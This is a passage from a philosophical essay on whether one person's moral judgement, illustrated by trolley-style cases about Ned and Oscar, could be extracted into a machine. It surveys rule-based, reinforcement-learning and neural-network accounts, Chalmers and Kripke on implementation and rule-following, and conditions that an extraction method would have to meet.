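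Ned's trunk runs from throwing the switch, to turning the train, to the train hitting the man, to the five being safe. In Oscar's, the trunk runs through the train hitting the heavy object, and the train hitting the man is on a branch.

The rules then apply to the tree. Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, takes from Mikhail a version of the double effect with four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself. The agent must intend the good outcomes and not the bad ones. There must be no way to get the good without the bad, and the bad must not be out of proportion to the good. Oscar meets all four. Ned needs the train to hit the man but would be just as happy if the man survived, so he fails the second condition only if the rule treats being hit as a harm in itself. Mikhail's rules therefore forbid intentional battery, meaning harmful contact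 without consent, as well as intentional killing.

If this account is right, there is a rule set to extract, and it may be quite short. But building the trees requires background knowledge for any story someone might tell, such as that a heavy body slows a train and that people do not normally agree to be run over. An engineer who had only the rules could not reproduce most of what the judge does when she reads about Ned.

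The responses to these two cases fit the account poorly. A grammatical rule usually gives a sharp answer, and hardly any English speakers accept "a red big balloon". But in the web study by Hauser and his co-authors, most people permitted Ned's act as well as Oscar's. Defenders of moral grammar can borrow the linguists' distinction between *competence*, what a speaker knows, and *performance*, what they say on a given occasion, which tiredness or distraction may affect. Some of the people who permitted Ned's act may have the rule but have failed to apply it. It is hard to believe that all of them did, and the theory becomes difficult to test if its defenders can dismiss a majority of answers as slips.

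The approach does suggest a way to look for rules. Kürthy checks whether ordinary people's judgements conform to the principle, widely supported among philosophers, that a person ought to do something only if they can. Kürthy's studies with Holly Lawford-Smith and Paulo Sousa indicate that they do, and Kürthy concludes that the principle is a constraint built into how the moral system processes cases.

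### A model that predicts permissibility

Most theories of moral judgement predict only that people will choose one thing more often in one situation than in another. Awad and colleagues consider this a serious weakness. Their programme, computational ethics, aims in part to replace such theories with algorithms that turn a definite input into a definite output. Kleiman-Weiner's model does this for the doctrine of double effect, predicting what share of people will call an act permissible.

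The model represents a dilemma as an *influence diagram*, a network with nodes for the agent's choices, the events that may follow, and the things the agent cares about. It calculates which plan serves the agent best, then tests whether he intends an outcome by removing it from the diagram, or fixing its value, and checking whether the best plan changes. In a case like Ned's, the agent would still throw the switch if the man were hit but survived, so he doesn't intend the death. He wouldn't throw it if the train were going to miss the man, so he intends the hitting. In Oscar's case the object stops the train whatever happens to the man, so Oscar intends neither the hitting nor the death.

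This simple test fails when an agent has more than one sufficient reason for acting. Kleiman-Weiner therefore adopts a fuller version that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed for questions about causes. It also covers what would happen if several things were different at once.

An observer usually doesn't know what an agent wants, so the model estimates that too. It starts from the assumption that people rarely want to kill anyone, then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to estimate which desires and values probably led to the act. If a man lets five strangers die to save his brother, the model infers that he puts family first, not that he wanted the strangers dead.

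Finally it calculates permissibility. Kleiman-Weiner gives separate formulas for bad intentions and for avoidable harm. For an action that causes harm, they combine into

permissibility = P(help) × (1 − P(harm)) × 1 / (1 + gap)

where P(help) is the probability that the agent intended to help, P(harm) is the probability that he intended harm, and the gap is how far the expected result of his act falls short of the best he could have achieved. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that someone meant to help and thinks there is a 10% chance that he meant harm. If no better act was available, permissibility is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a better act would have saved one more life, it drops to about 0.4.

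Kleiman-Weiner tested the model on 58 dilemmas in three online studies, with about 200 to 250 participants in each. The dilemmas varied the number of people on each track, whether one of them was the agent's brother, whether a second switch might be broken, and whether the agent owned valuable equipment on the line. Participants said whether the act was permissible, what the agent had intended and what he probably believed. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average answers was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The model has only four adjustable numbers, while a rival model that added up features of each scene has 96. When Kleiman-Weiner fitted both models to half the data and tested them on the other half, the correlation was 0.94 for the intention model and 0.71 for its rival.

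The model also correctly predicted some less obvious results. For example, people usually judge omissions leniently, but they judged an agent very harshly for leaving a switch alone when using it would certainly have saved everyone.

These results are impressive but have some limits. The correlation of 0.95 pools questions about permissibility with those about intentions and beliefs, so it does not measure how well the model predicts moral verdicts alone. It also concerns averages. If 60% of people permit an act, a model that outputs 0.6 describes the group perfectly, but no individual gave that answer. Kleiman-Weiner also supplied the diagrams, so the model was not tested on working out from a story what would stop the train.

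The studies also did not include a case like Ned's. Kleiman-Weiner used such a case to explain the model but did not ask participants about it. Taken literally, the formula predicts that almost nobody will permit Ned's act if intending to hit the man counts as intending harm, because P(harm) is then close to 1. If only an intended death counts, it predicts that people will judge Ned and Oscar alike. The actual figures of 56% and 72% fit neither prediction. The obvious fix is to let intended harm count heavily against an act without ruling it out, which would add another adjustable number.

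### Learned value

The second account replaces rules with learning from reward. *Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017) describes proposals by the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett that draw on two ways animals learn what to do. In *model-based* learning, the animal builds a model of how the world works and uses it to predict the consequences of each option. In *model-free* learning, it stores a single number for each action in each kind of situation, a running estimate of how well that action tends to turn out, and acts on the number without predicting consequences.

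In its simplest form, the stored number changes after each experience like this:

new value = old value + rate × (outcome − old value)

Suppose a child starts with no view about shoving people, so the value she gives it is 0. Each shove she sees or commits then ends badly, with an outcome of −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value after twenty shoves is about −0.88. If the next shove saves a life, with an outcome of +1, the value rises only to about −0.69.

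Railton gives the example of someone who always flips the light switch at the top of the cellar stairs, even when he is on his way down to replace the dead bulb. Cushman suggests that the reluctance to push the man off the footbridge works the same way. Violent shoving has a very negative stored value, and the unusual fact that this shove would save five people does not change it.

This account explains the footbridge case well, but not the judge's verdicts on Ned and Oscar. Both men throw a switch, and few people have learned from experience that throwing switches is bad, so on this account she should judge them alike.

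"Models of Morality" (Crockett, 2013) offers a possible explanation for why people judge Ned's and Oscar's cases differently. When people think through the possible consequences of an act, they tend to stop exploring a path as soon as it reaches something very unpleasant. In Ned's case, the path to the rescue runs through the train hitting a man, so a search that stops there never reaches the five survivors. In Oscar's case, it runs through the train hitting an object, and the man's death is on a separate path. A judge who searched this way would forbid Ned's act without needing a rule about means.

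Railton doubts that stored values explain even the footbridge case. A man whose light bulb has died would stop flipping the switch after a few weeks, yet philosophers who have thought about the footbridge for decades still feel that pushing is worse. (Perhaps nothing has retrained them, since they have only thought about pushing and have not seen it turn out well.) Railton proposes that people's intuitions summarise a rich learned model of situations and people, most of it outside their awareness. When they imagine someone pushing the man off the footbridge, they also form an impression of what the pusher must be like.

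Railton polled students in his ethics classes, who answered anonymously on handheld devices. In the case he calls Loop, which closely resembles Ned's, a man on a side loop stops the train before it reaches the five. In Beckon, the agent gestures to a large man, who steps onto the track and stops the train. In Wave, the agent waves five workers out of danger, but a sixth sees the gesture and steps into the train's path. In Bus, the agent saves five passengers by pushing a large man onto a suicide bomber who is about to board.

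| Case | Said the agent should act | Uses the man as a means | Direct force | Would trust the agent less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | No | No | 18% |
| Loop | 90% | Yes | No | No figure |
| Wave | 87% | No | No | 13% |
| Bus | 70% | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Beckon | 42% | Yes | No | 79% |
| Footbridge | 41% | Yes | Yes | 78% |

Neither using a man as a means nor using direct force predicts these answers, since Bus involves both and most students approved. Loss of trust fits the answers much better. It isn't just another way of expressing disapproval, since 41% of the students said they would push the man off the footbridge but none said they would trust a friend more for doing so. The table also illustrates Dancy's holism, because using a man's body to block a danger seems to matter a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others.

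The polls are weak evidence, as Railton acknowledges. Each had about 30 to 45 respondents, he did not control the order of the cases, and the students saw one another's results. He also asked whether the agent *should* act, whereas Hauser and his co-authors asked whether Ned *may*. Still, 90% approval in Loop is hard to reconcile with a strong and widely shared rule against using people as means. Railton's account allows that the judge may have learned to see someone like Ned as callous, but it doesn't predict that she has.

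Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, applies the same theory of learning to the question of what a machine would have to learn. The theory distinguishes reward from value. A *reward function* is a numerical statement of what an agent values, and it gives each situation a score. A *value function* forecasts how much reward will follow from a situation, counting later rewards for less:

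value = expected (*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …)

where each *r* is a reward and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that have become associated with reward and so feel good or bad in themselves, and that these feelings are at least part of how the brain stores its value function. If "using someone" has acquired a bad feeling, and the judge sees Ned's act as using someone, then she will forbid it.

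On this account, a machine would extract a value function. It would learn what a person finds rewarding, map their concepts and the feelings attached to each, and use the map to rank outcomes. Sotala argues that this would handle new circumstances better than a list of preferences. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above his land without limit. Aeroplanes made that absurd, and Congress declared the airways public. A machine given only the old preference would have had to ground the planes, whereas one that had also learned why people cared about owning land could have inferred that landowners would lose very little.

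However, the map would not be fixed. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but Sotala cites an experiment in which rats deprived of salt began to want it before tasting it in that state. If moral feelings behave similarly, the machine would need to account for how the judge's values shift with her state and circumstances. It would also need her concepts, since it couldn't apply the value she attaches to "using someone" unless it could recognise when someone is being used.

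Sotala acknowledges several gaps in the proposal. It is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and it would not have predicted the known result that less emotional people more often favour sacrificing one person to save several. People's values also conflict, and the order in which they think through their dilemmas may affect which values they end up with, so there may be no single final set of values to find.

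### Principles without sentences

The third account is based on trained networks. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995) that moral knowledge is a skill of recognition, stored in the strengths of the connections between neurons. A network turns each case into a pattern of activity, which one can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. Training moves the points until cases of the same kind cluster around a typical example, or *prototype*. On this account, the judge would forbid Ned's act because it falls nearer to her prototype of using someone, while Oscar's falls nearer to a rescue with a tragic accident.

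Marcello Guarini applied part of this idea in a 2006 paper, "Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases". He trained a small neural network on simple descriptions of killing and letting die, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The network could then classify new cases sensibly, though nobody had given it a principle. This supports Dancy's suggestion that classifying moral cases does not require consulting principles. But Guarini's descriptions already stated things like the agent's motive, which people normally have to work out. A network given "harm used as a means" as an input could easily separate Ned from Oscar, but it would have much more difficulty discovering the difference from the wording of the two stories.

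In "Morphological Rationalism and the Psychology of Moral Judgment" (2007), Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons take a position between Churchland's and Mikhail's. They think a mind can embody a principle in its standing structure without representing it anywhere. A coin-sorting machine is a rough analogy. Coins roll past a row of slots of increasing width and drop through the first one they fit. The machine sorts by diameter, and changing the width of a slot would change how it sorts, but it contains no statement about diameters. Similarly, the judge's mind might be structured so that harm used as a means counts against an act, with no stored sentence to that effect. Her verdict on Ned would then rest on a real moral reason even though she can't report it.

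On Cushman and Young's account, the judge's mind would merely conform to the principle. Such a mind is hard to distinguish from one that embodies the principle, because the two would agree about Ned and Oscar. They could disagree about accidents, where only a mind that embodies the principle would have any reason to treat means as worse. Finding out which kind of mind the judge has would therefore require testing her on such cases.

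On this third account, the thing to extract is a trained structure, consisting of a very large set of connection strengths and the wiring that gives them meaning. Someone might copy this structure without being able to say what it does. If part of it embodies a principle, an investigator might be able to state that principle. The rest could be as uncodifiable as McDowell supposed and still be a procedure.

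### Changing one's mind

Guarini found a limit to what networks of this kind explain. Besides classifying cases, people notice when two of their verdicts seem inconsistent, look for a relevant difference between the cases, and change one of the verdicts if they can't find one. He argued that principles best explain how people reclassify cases in this way, even if they play no part in the first verdict.

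Rawls had made such revision central to moral philosophy. He called its goal *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person's principles and considered judgements support each other after she has revised both where necessary. Morality differs from grammar in this respect. An English speaker who learns the rule for ordering adjectives does not start to wonder whether "a red big balloon" is correct after all, but someone who learns what has been causing her moral judgements may well reconsider them.

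Awad and colleagues base computational ethics on a version of this process, and illustrate it with the problem of matching donated kidneys to patients. A program might begin by maximising the number of transplants. Several ways of matching usually tie for the maximum, so the designers could break ties using features that ordinary people think important, such as a patient's general health. They might then find from the results that the program disadvantages poorer patients, because poverty tends to bring other illnesses. If so, they would revise the principles and repeat the process until principles and intuitions agreed.

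The final program would not reproduce anyone's original judgement. The judge's own judgement could also change. If someone pointed out that she treats harm as worse when it is a means, she might adopt that as a principle, or she might decide that it is no reason to condemn Ned, much as some people disowned the contact principle. Her original verdicts on Ned and Oscar are compatible with either response, so a system trained only on verdicts like those could not predict which she would choose.

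## What it means for a procedure to be in a brain

Rules, stored values and trained networks are rival accounts of the judge's moral algorithm, but all three place it in her brain. Her brain cells carry no labels such as "means" or "forbidden", so something else must make it true that they carry out one procedure and not another. Some philosophers doubt that anything does. If they are right, even a perfect scan of her brain would not give a designer the algorithm he wants.

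### Rocks that compute

On one natural view, a brain carries out a procedure if its physical states can be paired with the procedure's steps so that both occur in the same order. Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that this test is far too easy to pass, because an ordinary rock passes it for every procedure of a simple kind. Chalmers explains and answers Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

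The procedures here are *finite-state automata*, imaginary machines with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state follows which. A very small one has two states, A and B, and switches between them once a minute. A rock's exact physical condition never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it. We can call its condition in the first minute *s*₁, in the second *s*₂, and so on.

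| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's condition | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₆ | *s*₇ |
| Machine's state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Anyone can then define "state A" as being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and "state B" as being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆. On that definition, the rock has switched between A and B for seven minutes, as the machine should. The method needs only a rock that keeps changing, so it would also work for a machine with a thousand states. John Searle made a similar claim in 1990, that under the right interpretation his wall was running the word processor WordStar. If Putnam and Searle are right, the judge's moral algorithm is in her brain but also in her front door, so the claim that it is in her brain is true but uninformative.

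Chalmers replies that the definition only covers what the rock happened to do. A system carries out a procedure only if it would also have made the right moves in other circumstances. If a cloud had moved off the sun at 12:03, the rock would have warmed up and entered a condition that is neither A nor B. Most machines also have states that they don't enter on a particular run, with rules for what follows them, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those.

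The difference is easiest to see in a machine that responds to input. Suppose, as a great simplification, that the judge's procedure has three states, called waiting, forbidding and permitting. When she is waiting, a story in which harm is the means moves her to forbidding, and a story in which harm is a side effect moves her to permitting. Turning the page returns her to waiting. If she reads about Ned and then about Oscar, she goes through waiting, forbidding, waiting and permitting. If someone reads the same stories aloud to a rock, the rock also goes through four conditions, and we can give them those labels in the same order. But if Oscar's story had come first, the judge would have gone to permitting first. The rock would have gone through much the same conditions as before, so the same labels would have put it in the forbidding state for Oscar's story.

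Chalmers shows how to repair the rock example. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that goes through a fixed series of conditions whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial's unused settings supply conditions to pair with the states that the machine did not visit. Chalmers proves that anything with a clock and a dial carries out every automaton that takes no input. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they never branch in response to anything.

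Putnam accepted that a rock cannot carry out an automaton that takes inputs, but he argued that any system with the right output for every input carries out every automaton with those outputs. Chalmers finds this almost true. It holds if the system also has a dial and records all its inputs. Each history of inputs then leaves the system in a different condition, and we can label that condition with the state that any such automaton would have reached. The labels are right even for histories that never occurred. A judge who carried such a record and a dial in her pocket would therefore count as working both forwards from the switch and backwards from the rescue, since both procedures give the same verdicts. Saying that either procedure was in her brain would tell us nothing beyond what her verdicts were.

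Chalmers therefore requires the parts of the system to match as well. He describes the state of a procedure as a list of components, like the cells of a spreadsheet, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. Every region must change in the right way for every combination of the other regions' states. A fake can meet this condition only if each region keeps a record of the previous states of all the regions. With three regions, the record triples in length at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original length, which no rock could hold. Chalmers thinks such a system should not count even if it could exist, but leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

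Chalmers's condition may also be too strict. Computers move data around in memory, so a given item may have no fixed place, and he grants that the definition may need loosening for such cases. It may need the same loosening for brains. In a trained network of the kind Churchland described, one set of connections stores many concepts at once, and no concept has a region to itself.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system matches the *trace* of a program, meaning the series of states the program goes through on one run. Bishop is concerned with whether mental states could be states of a computer, and what a system would have done in other circumstances may be irrelevant to what it feels now. But it must matter for extraction, because the designer wants verdicts on cases the judge has never met, and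 a trace of one afternoon's reading contains no such verdicts.

Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock, but he still expects a brain to carry out many procedures, depending on which part one looks at and in how much detail. This is usually harmless, since a description of the judge's neurons and a description in terms of means and side effects could both be true. But it can also be unclear which of two procedures a single part carries out. For example, a component might give a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high stands for "yes", but "or" if high stands for "no", because its output is then "yes" whenever at least one input is. Both descriptions hold for every possible input. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to carry out different complex automata at the same time.

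June Ku's proposal for reading values from a causal model of a brain requires a mapping from brain states to a decision algorithm, so it needs a way to choose among the candidate mappings. In the judge's case, the process starts with a printed story and ends with her saying "forbidden". This input and output narrow the choice, but only if something settles what she means by "forbidden".

### Plus, quus and the judge

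Saul Kripke asked what could settle such a thing in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using an argument he found in Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

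Every sum she has done fits both plus and quus, and if she meant quus she ought to answer 5. Nobody, including Kripke, believes she meant quus, but it is hard to say which fact about her makes that false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic is asking for such a fact, not asking how she can be sure of what she meant. He lets her remember her whole past perfectly and cite anything in it. She might recall learning to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. The sceptic then suggests that by "count" she meant "quount", which matches counting for small heaps but not for large ones.

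Suppose the judge has never considered a case in which more than a thousand lives were at stake. Her verdicts fit the principle that one may not harm a person as a means, but they fit equally well a rule that forbids such harm only when a thousand lives or fewer are at stake. Everybody knows how the person would continue in arithmetic, where the rival rule is absurd, but in ethics the rival rule is a respectable position, since some philosophers hold that the prohibition on using people gives way once enough lives depend on it. The judge may not know which rule she follows, and a designer who had only her past verdicts would have to guess.

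One reply is that her rule depends on what she is disposed to say, not just on what she has said. On this view, if she would forbid sacrificing one man to save two thousand, she does not follow the rival rule, even if nobody ever asks her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three problems for this reply in the case of addition: dispositions are finite, they include dispositions to make mistakes, and they concern what a person would do, not what she should do.

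Some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so nobody is disposed to add them. A version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers therefore fits all of a person's dispositions. Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions are also infinite in a sense, since a glass is fragile even in places it could never reach, such as Alpha Centauri. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would be the same sort of object there, but a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add the enormous numbers, and we can't learn anything about her from what she would do with such a brain. The problem matters less for extraction than for a theory of meaning, because hardly anyone needs a verdict on a story too long to read. But a capable agent might have to choose between plans with more consequences than a person could take in, and the judge has no dispositions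 about those plans.

Errors are a greater worry. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If he means whatever he is disposed to say, he is correctly computing some other function rather than adding badly. The judge might skim long stories, miss the fact that the man's body stops the train, and permit the act. A purely dispositional account would count this as part of her rule, which would then forbid using people as a means in short stories but not in long ones. The rule would also include the effects of tiredness and of the order in which she reads the cases.

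Jared Warren (2020) proposed counting only the answers a person gives in normal conditions, when she is clear-headed rather than drunk or exhausted. He also required that the share of her answers that differ from the sum shrink toward zero as she answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person might still mean some quus-like function and keep getting it wrong. Ruling this out seems to require adding that she means addition in normal conditions, which is what Warren set out to explain. Warren could fairly answer that this is not a real possibility, since on his view meaning addition is just answering in this steady way.

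It is harder to decide which states are normal for the judge than for the adder. Nobody wants the verdicts she gives when drunk, but the case is less clear if she condemns Ned more harshly after her brother dies in an accident. Grief may be distorting her judgement, or she may now better understand what a death amounts to. People can check independently which conditions help someone add correctly, but they have no agreed way to check which conditions help her judge well. A designer who decides which of her states are normal would therefore be making a moral decision for her.

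Another reply looks at the mechanism that produces the answers. Noam Chomsky defended linguistics against Kripke's argument in *Knowledge of Language* (1986). He argued that linguists attribute a rule to a speaker as part of their best theory of her competence, and count her slips as performance. A similar argument applies to someone who adds column by column. She has a step for adding two digits and a step for carrying, but no step that compares the numbers with 57, which quus requires. The way she produces her answers therefore distinguishes addition from quus, even for numbers below 57, where both functions give the same answers. Similarly, the judge's brain either has or lacks something that responds to the number of lives and switches off her objection to using people. An investigator could in principle find out which, though it would take difficult neuroscience.

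This reply relies on an account of implementation like Chalmers's, because there has to be a fact about which set of steps the mechanism carries out. It also faces a problem Kripke raised about calculating machines. When a machine jams, nothing in its physics makes the jammed movements a malfunction and the others correct. People can tell which are which because they know what the designer intended, but the judge has no designer. *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply* argues that Chomsky does not escape the paradox, and that this leaves psychologists of language who rely on his theory with a dilemma. Studying the mechanism can still show that, for example, the length of the story affects the judge by exhausting her attention and not through anything she treats as a reason. That is good evidence that the effect is an error, though someone still has to decide that attention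 should not count.

Kripke found a solution in Wittgenstein that gives up the search for a fact about the individual. On this view, other people can properly say that someone means addition if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. By the same standard, the judge can disagree with her neighbours about Ned and still mean what they mean by "forbidden", provided they agree about plenty of other acts. But agreement on ordinary cases does not settle how she should apply the word in strange ones, and a designer most needs her verdict where her neighbours have no settled practice.

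Others conclude that facts about meaning are basic and cannot be explained in other terms. Boghossian argues that if what people mean is determinate at all, no facts that leave meaning out could determine it. A complete scan might then let us predict every word the judge would say without revealing which rule she was following.

A designer who wants to extract her judgement without her mistakes has to settle this dispute, because he needs a standard for which of her verdicts are mistakes. He can ignore it if he only wants to predict her verdicts, mistakes included, since for that he needs only her dispositions. A theorem about values and planners formalizes a similar difficulty for agents in general.

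### Whether the moral part comes away from the rest

Designers of artificial agents often separate an agent's values from its planning, so that they can replace the reward function without changing the planner. If the judge's mind had this design, someone could copy only her values into a machine. Several writers on AI safety deny that human minds work this way, for two main reasons.

A person's goal of going to the gym exists only in a description of the world that contains gyms, people and journeys, and is not a wish for her atoms to be in a certain arrangement. A machine that shares her goal must therefore have those concepts and the others they depend on. In principle, it could do without them by scoring every possible history of the world, down to the atoms, but that list would be far too large to build or use. Any version small enough to use has to keep her concepts and her ways of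 reasoning with them, and on this view it ends up as more or less the whole mind.

The other reason is that the brain may have no line between values and the rest of the mechanism. Suppose a moth flies straight by keeping the moon at a constant angle, and circles a lamp because it steers by the lamp in the same way. We could say that it believes the lamp is the moon, that it likes being near lamps, or that it just has a steering habit, and its wiring would be the same in each case. If people are like the moth, their values belong to the whole mechanism and its surroundings, and moving part of the mechanism elsewhere would produce different values.

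On Cushman and Young's account, this could happen to the judge. Her only moral rule might be that intentional harm is wrong, and she might judge Ned and Oscar differently because she attributes different intentions to them. A designer could carefully extract that rule but install it in a machine that attributes intentions by another method, such as counting every foreseen effect as intended. The machine would have her rule but would forbid Oscar's act as well as Ned's.

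A partial separation can still be useful. In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, called a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. In an office building, for example, heat moves quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so one can study a single room for an hour without considering the others. The judge's mind seems to have some of this structure. If she learned that the heavy man on Ned's side track was a dummy, she would change her verdict and permit what Ned does, but nobody would say that her values had changed. The moth's steering is a poor model for her judgement because it doesn't respond to information in this way.

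Kleiman-Weiner's model is also evidence for partial separation, because it keeps the facts of a dilemma separate from the formula for permissibility and predicts people's average answers well. But he tested it on very similar dilemmas, so it gives little idea of how cleanly the facts and the formula would separate across all of a person's moral judgements.

A designer who accepted partial separation would transfer more than a rule, but not the whole mind. In the judge's case, the designer would have to include her way of telling intended effects from foreseen ones and whatever she uses to recognise that someone is being used, but could leave out what she knows about trains. Leaving out such knowledge would often be an improvement. Some of the people who judged Ned's case seem to have thought that a man's body can't stop a train, and a machine with their values but a better knowledge of physics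 would avoid that mistake, which a copy of their whole minds would repeat.

Some reactions will still be hard to classify as either part of what a person values or a fault in how they apply those values. One example is the reaction to physical contact that some people disown. Knowing exactly how it works in the brain might not settle which it is.

### A judge who always asks her friend

Even a complete account of the judge's brain would be too narrow if part of her judging takes place outside it. Andrew Sneddon defends this possibility in *Like-Minded: Externalism and Moral Psychology* (2011). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he applies to morality the *extended mind hypothesis*, on which some of a person's thinking includes things beyond her body. Sneddon claims that another person's judgement or emotion can partly constitute someone's capacity to judge, not just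 influence her judgements, so that the two of them use the same system to think.

Sneddon is writing about where thinking happens. Roughly, he counts a person and her surroundings as one system if they are closely enough integrated in what they cause and what they do, and if the combination plays a repeatable part in producing something. This differs from the more familiar view that the meaning of a person's thoughts depends on her surroundings, for example on how her community uses "permissible". On that view, all of the judge's thinking might still take place in her head, although what she was thinking about would depend on other people.

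Suppose the judge has a friend, Ruth. They have argued about right and wrong for twenty years, and the judge has picked up many of Ruth's opinions. Ruth is a cause of the procedure, but she isn't part of it, because the judge would go on giving the same verdicts if she moved abroad tomorrow.

Suppose instead that the judge sometimes telephones Ruth and considers her opinion, but doesn't always agree with it. Her opinion is then an input, like a fact in the story. It can change the verdict, but the judge decides how much weight to give it.

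Finally, suppose that the judge takes every case to Ruth and adopts whatever she says. If Ruth changes her mind about people like Ned, the judge's next verdict changes too, even though nothing in the judge has changed. The link is constant and reliable. Sneddon's description seems natural here, because nearly all of the process that distinguishes Ned from Oscar happens in Ruth's head.

A defender of the ordinary view can still reply that the judge has a very short procedure, "ask Ruth and repeat the answer", and that all of it is in her own brain. Chalmers's account of implementation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. If the inputs are the story and Ruth's reply, the judge alone carries out the short procedure, and she would do so whatever Ruth replied. If the story is the only input, the judge alone carries out no procedure that ends in a verdict, because the same state of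 her brain leads to "forbidden" or "permitted" depending on Ruth, and only the two of them together get from the story to a verdict. Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether one counts Ruth as part of the system.

The choice is easier for extraction, because the new system has to reach verdicts without help. Someone who scanned only the judge would get an instruction to telephone Ruth, and would have to extract Ruth's judgement as well.

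Few people defer to a friend this completely, so Sneddon's thesis depends on how closely real people are tied to those around them when they judge. He points to the strong pressure to conform. But a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that he assumes the extended mind hypothesis and leaves its defence to others, so his arguments are unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts it. The reviewer also objects to Sneddon's later argument that, because circumstances strongly influence what people do, beliefs and desires alone do not produce actions. The reviewer replies that circumstances might work by changing people's beliefs and desires, which then produce the action. Similarly, pressure to conform could change what a person thinks, and she would then reach her moral verdict by herself.

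The experiments on Ned and Oscar give some support to the ordinary view, since participants could answer on a website without discussing the cases with anyone. Railton's students saw the results of each poll before answering the next, and their classmates' answers may have influenced their later ones. People probably settle familiar cases alone but look to others when they are unsure. If so, an investigator who tested the judge only in isolation would get her verdicts on the easy cases right but might miss how she settles the hard ones. Copying the friends she consults would not fully solve this, because friends change their minds. If the judge trusts Ruth partly because Ruth keeps thinking, a copy of the two of them as they are today would gradually come to disagree with the judge.

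## What an extraction method has to specify

People who hope for extraction usually start from the fact that nobody has written down the judge's procedure. This can mean that the judge cannot state it, that the designer never states it, or that no compact statement of it exists. All three may be true, but none follows from the others.

### Three senses of "not written down"

A psychologist who studied enough of her verdicts might work out that she follows the principle of double effect and type that principle into a machine. This might be very useful, but by definition it wouldn't be extraction, because the machine's designer would have stated her procedure in a line or two, even though she still couldn't.

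The students who condemned Julie and Mark could state their rule about incest, but a program trained on their verdicts could learn the rule without any programmer typing it in.

Some procedures can be written down, but only at length. For example, an accountant can hand over the tax code as a statement of how to work out a tax bill, and a programmer can turn it into software. But the tax code runs to thousands of pages, and no one-page version would give every taxpayer the same bill as the full code does.

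A fitted model is a program whose numbers, or weights, a computer has adjusted until its answers match a set of examples. Such programs can tell breeds of dog apart, which the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives as an example of something people can do but can't describe precisely enough for a computer. The model's procedure is written down in the most literal sense, because the weights are stored in a file. Printed at 500 weights to a page, a model with a hundred million of them would fill 200,000 pages. But nobody stated the procedure, since the designer wrote only the program that adjusts the weights. The file's size doesn't rule out a short statement of the procedure, because the model might have learned the equivalent of a one-line rule about means and side effects, spread over millions of weights.

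Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two of these senses in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. He thinks his preferences probably have no simple specification, and that if they had one, he certainly wouldn't know it. If the judge merely can't state her procedure, a patient psychologist might state it for her, but if no compact statement exists, a designer has to train a system or copy one.

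### Six conditions

An instruction such as "forbid whatever she would forbid" is not yet a method. The six conditions below are a proposal for what a designer has to settle before anyone can judge whether a method would work. Philosophers have argued for several of them separately, but the list as a whole does not come from the literature.

1. **Data:** the designer says what information about the person the method takes in.
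2. **Choice:** there is a rule for choosing among the procedures that fit the data.
3. **Errors:** the designer says which of the person's verdicts, if any, count as mistakes.
4. **New cases:** the method yields verdicts on cases the person never judged.
5. **Independence:** no step requires the moral knowledge that the method is supposed to supply.
6. **Failure:** some possible result would show that the method had failed.

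Rawls faced similar choices in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted principles that would reproduce the intuitive verdicts of competent people when someone applied them deliberately. Extraction differs from his project in two ways. It doesn't need principles in ordinary language that an average person could use, and it concerns one judge rather than competent people generally.

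"Learn it from her brain" is too vague to meet the condition on data. A map of her neural connections, a recording made while she reads about Ned, and a list of her answers are different kinds of data and could produce different machines. Even a designer who uses only her answers must decide which ones. Rawls used only verdicts that people felt sure of, had reached after looking into the facts, and had no personal stake in. He excluded hypothetical cases, which would rule out those of Ned and Oscar. He also excluded verdicts that people had reached by consciously applying a principle, because they can't fairly test that principle.

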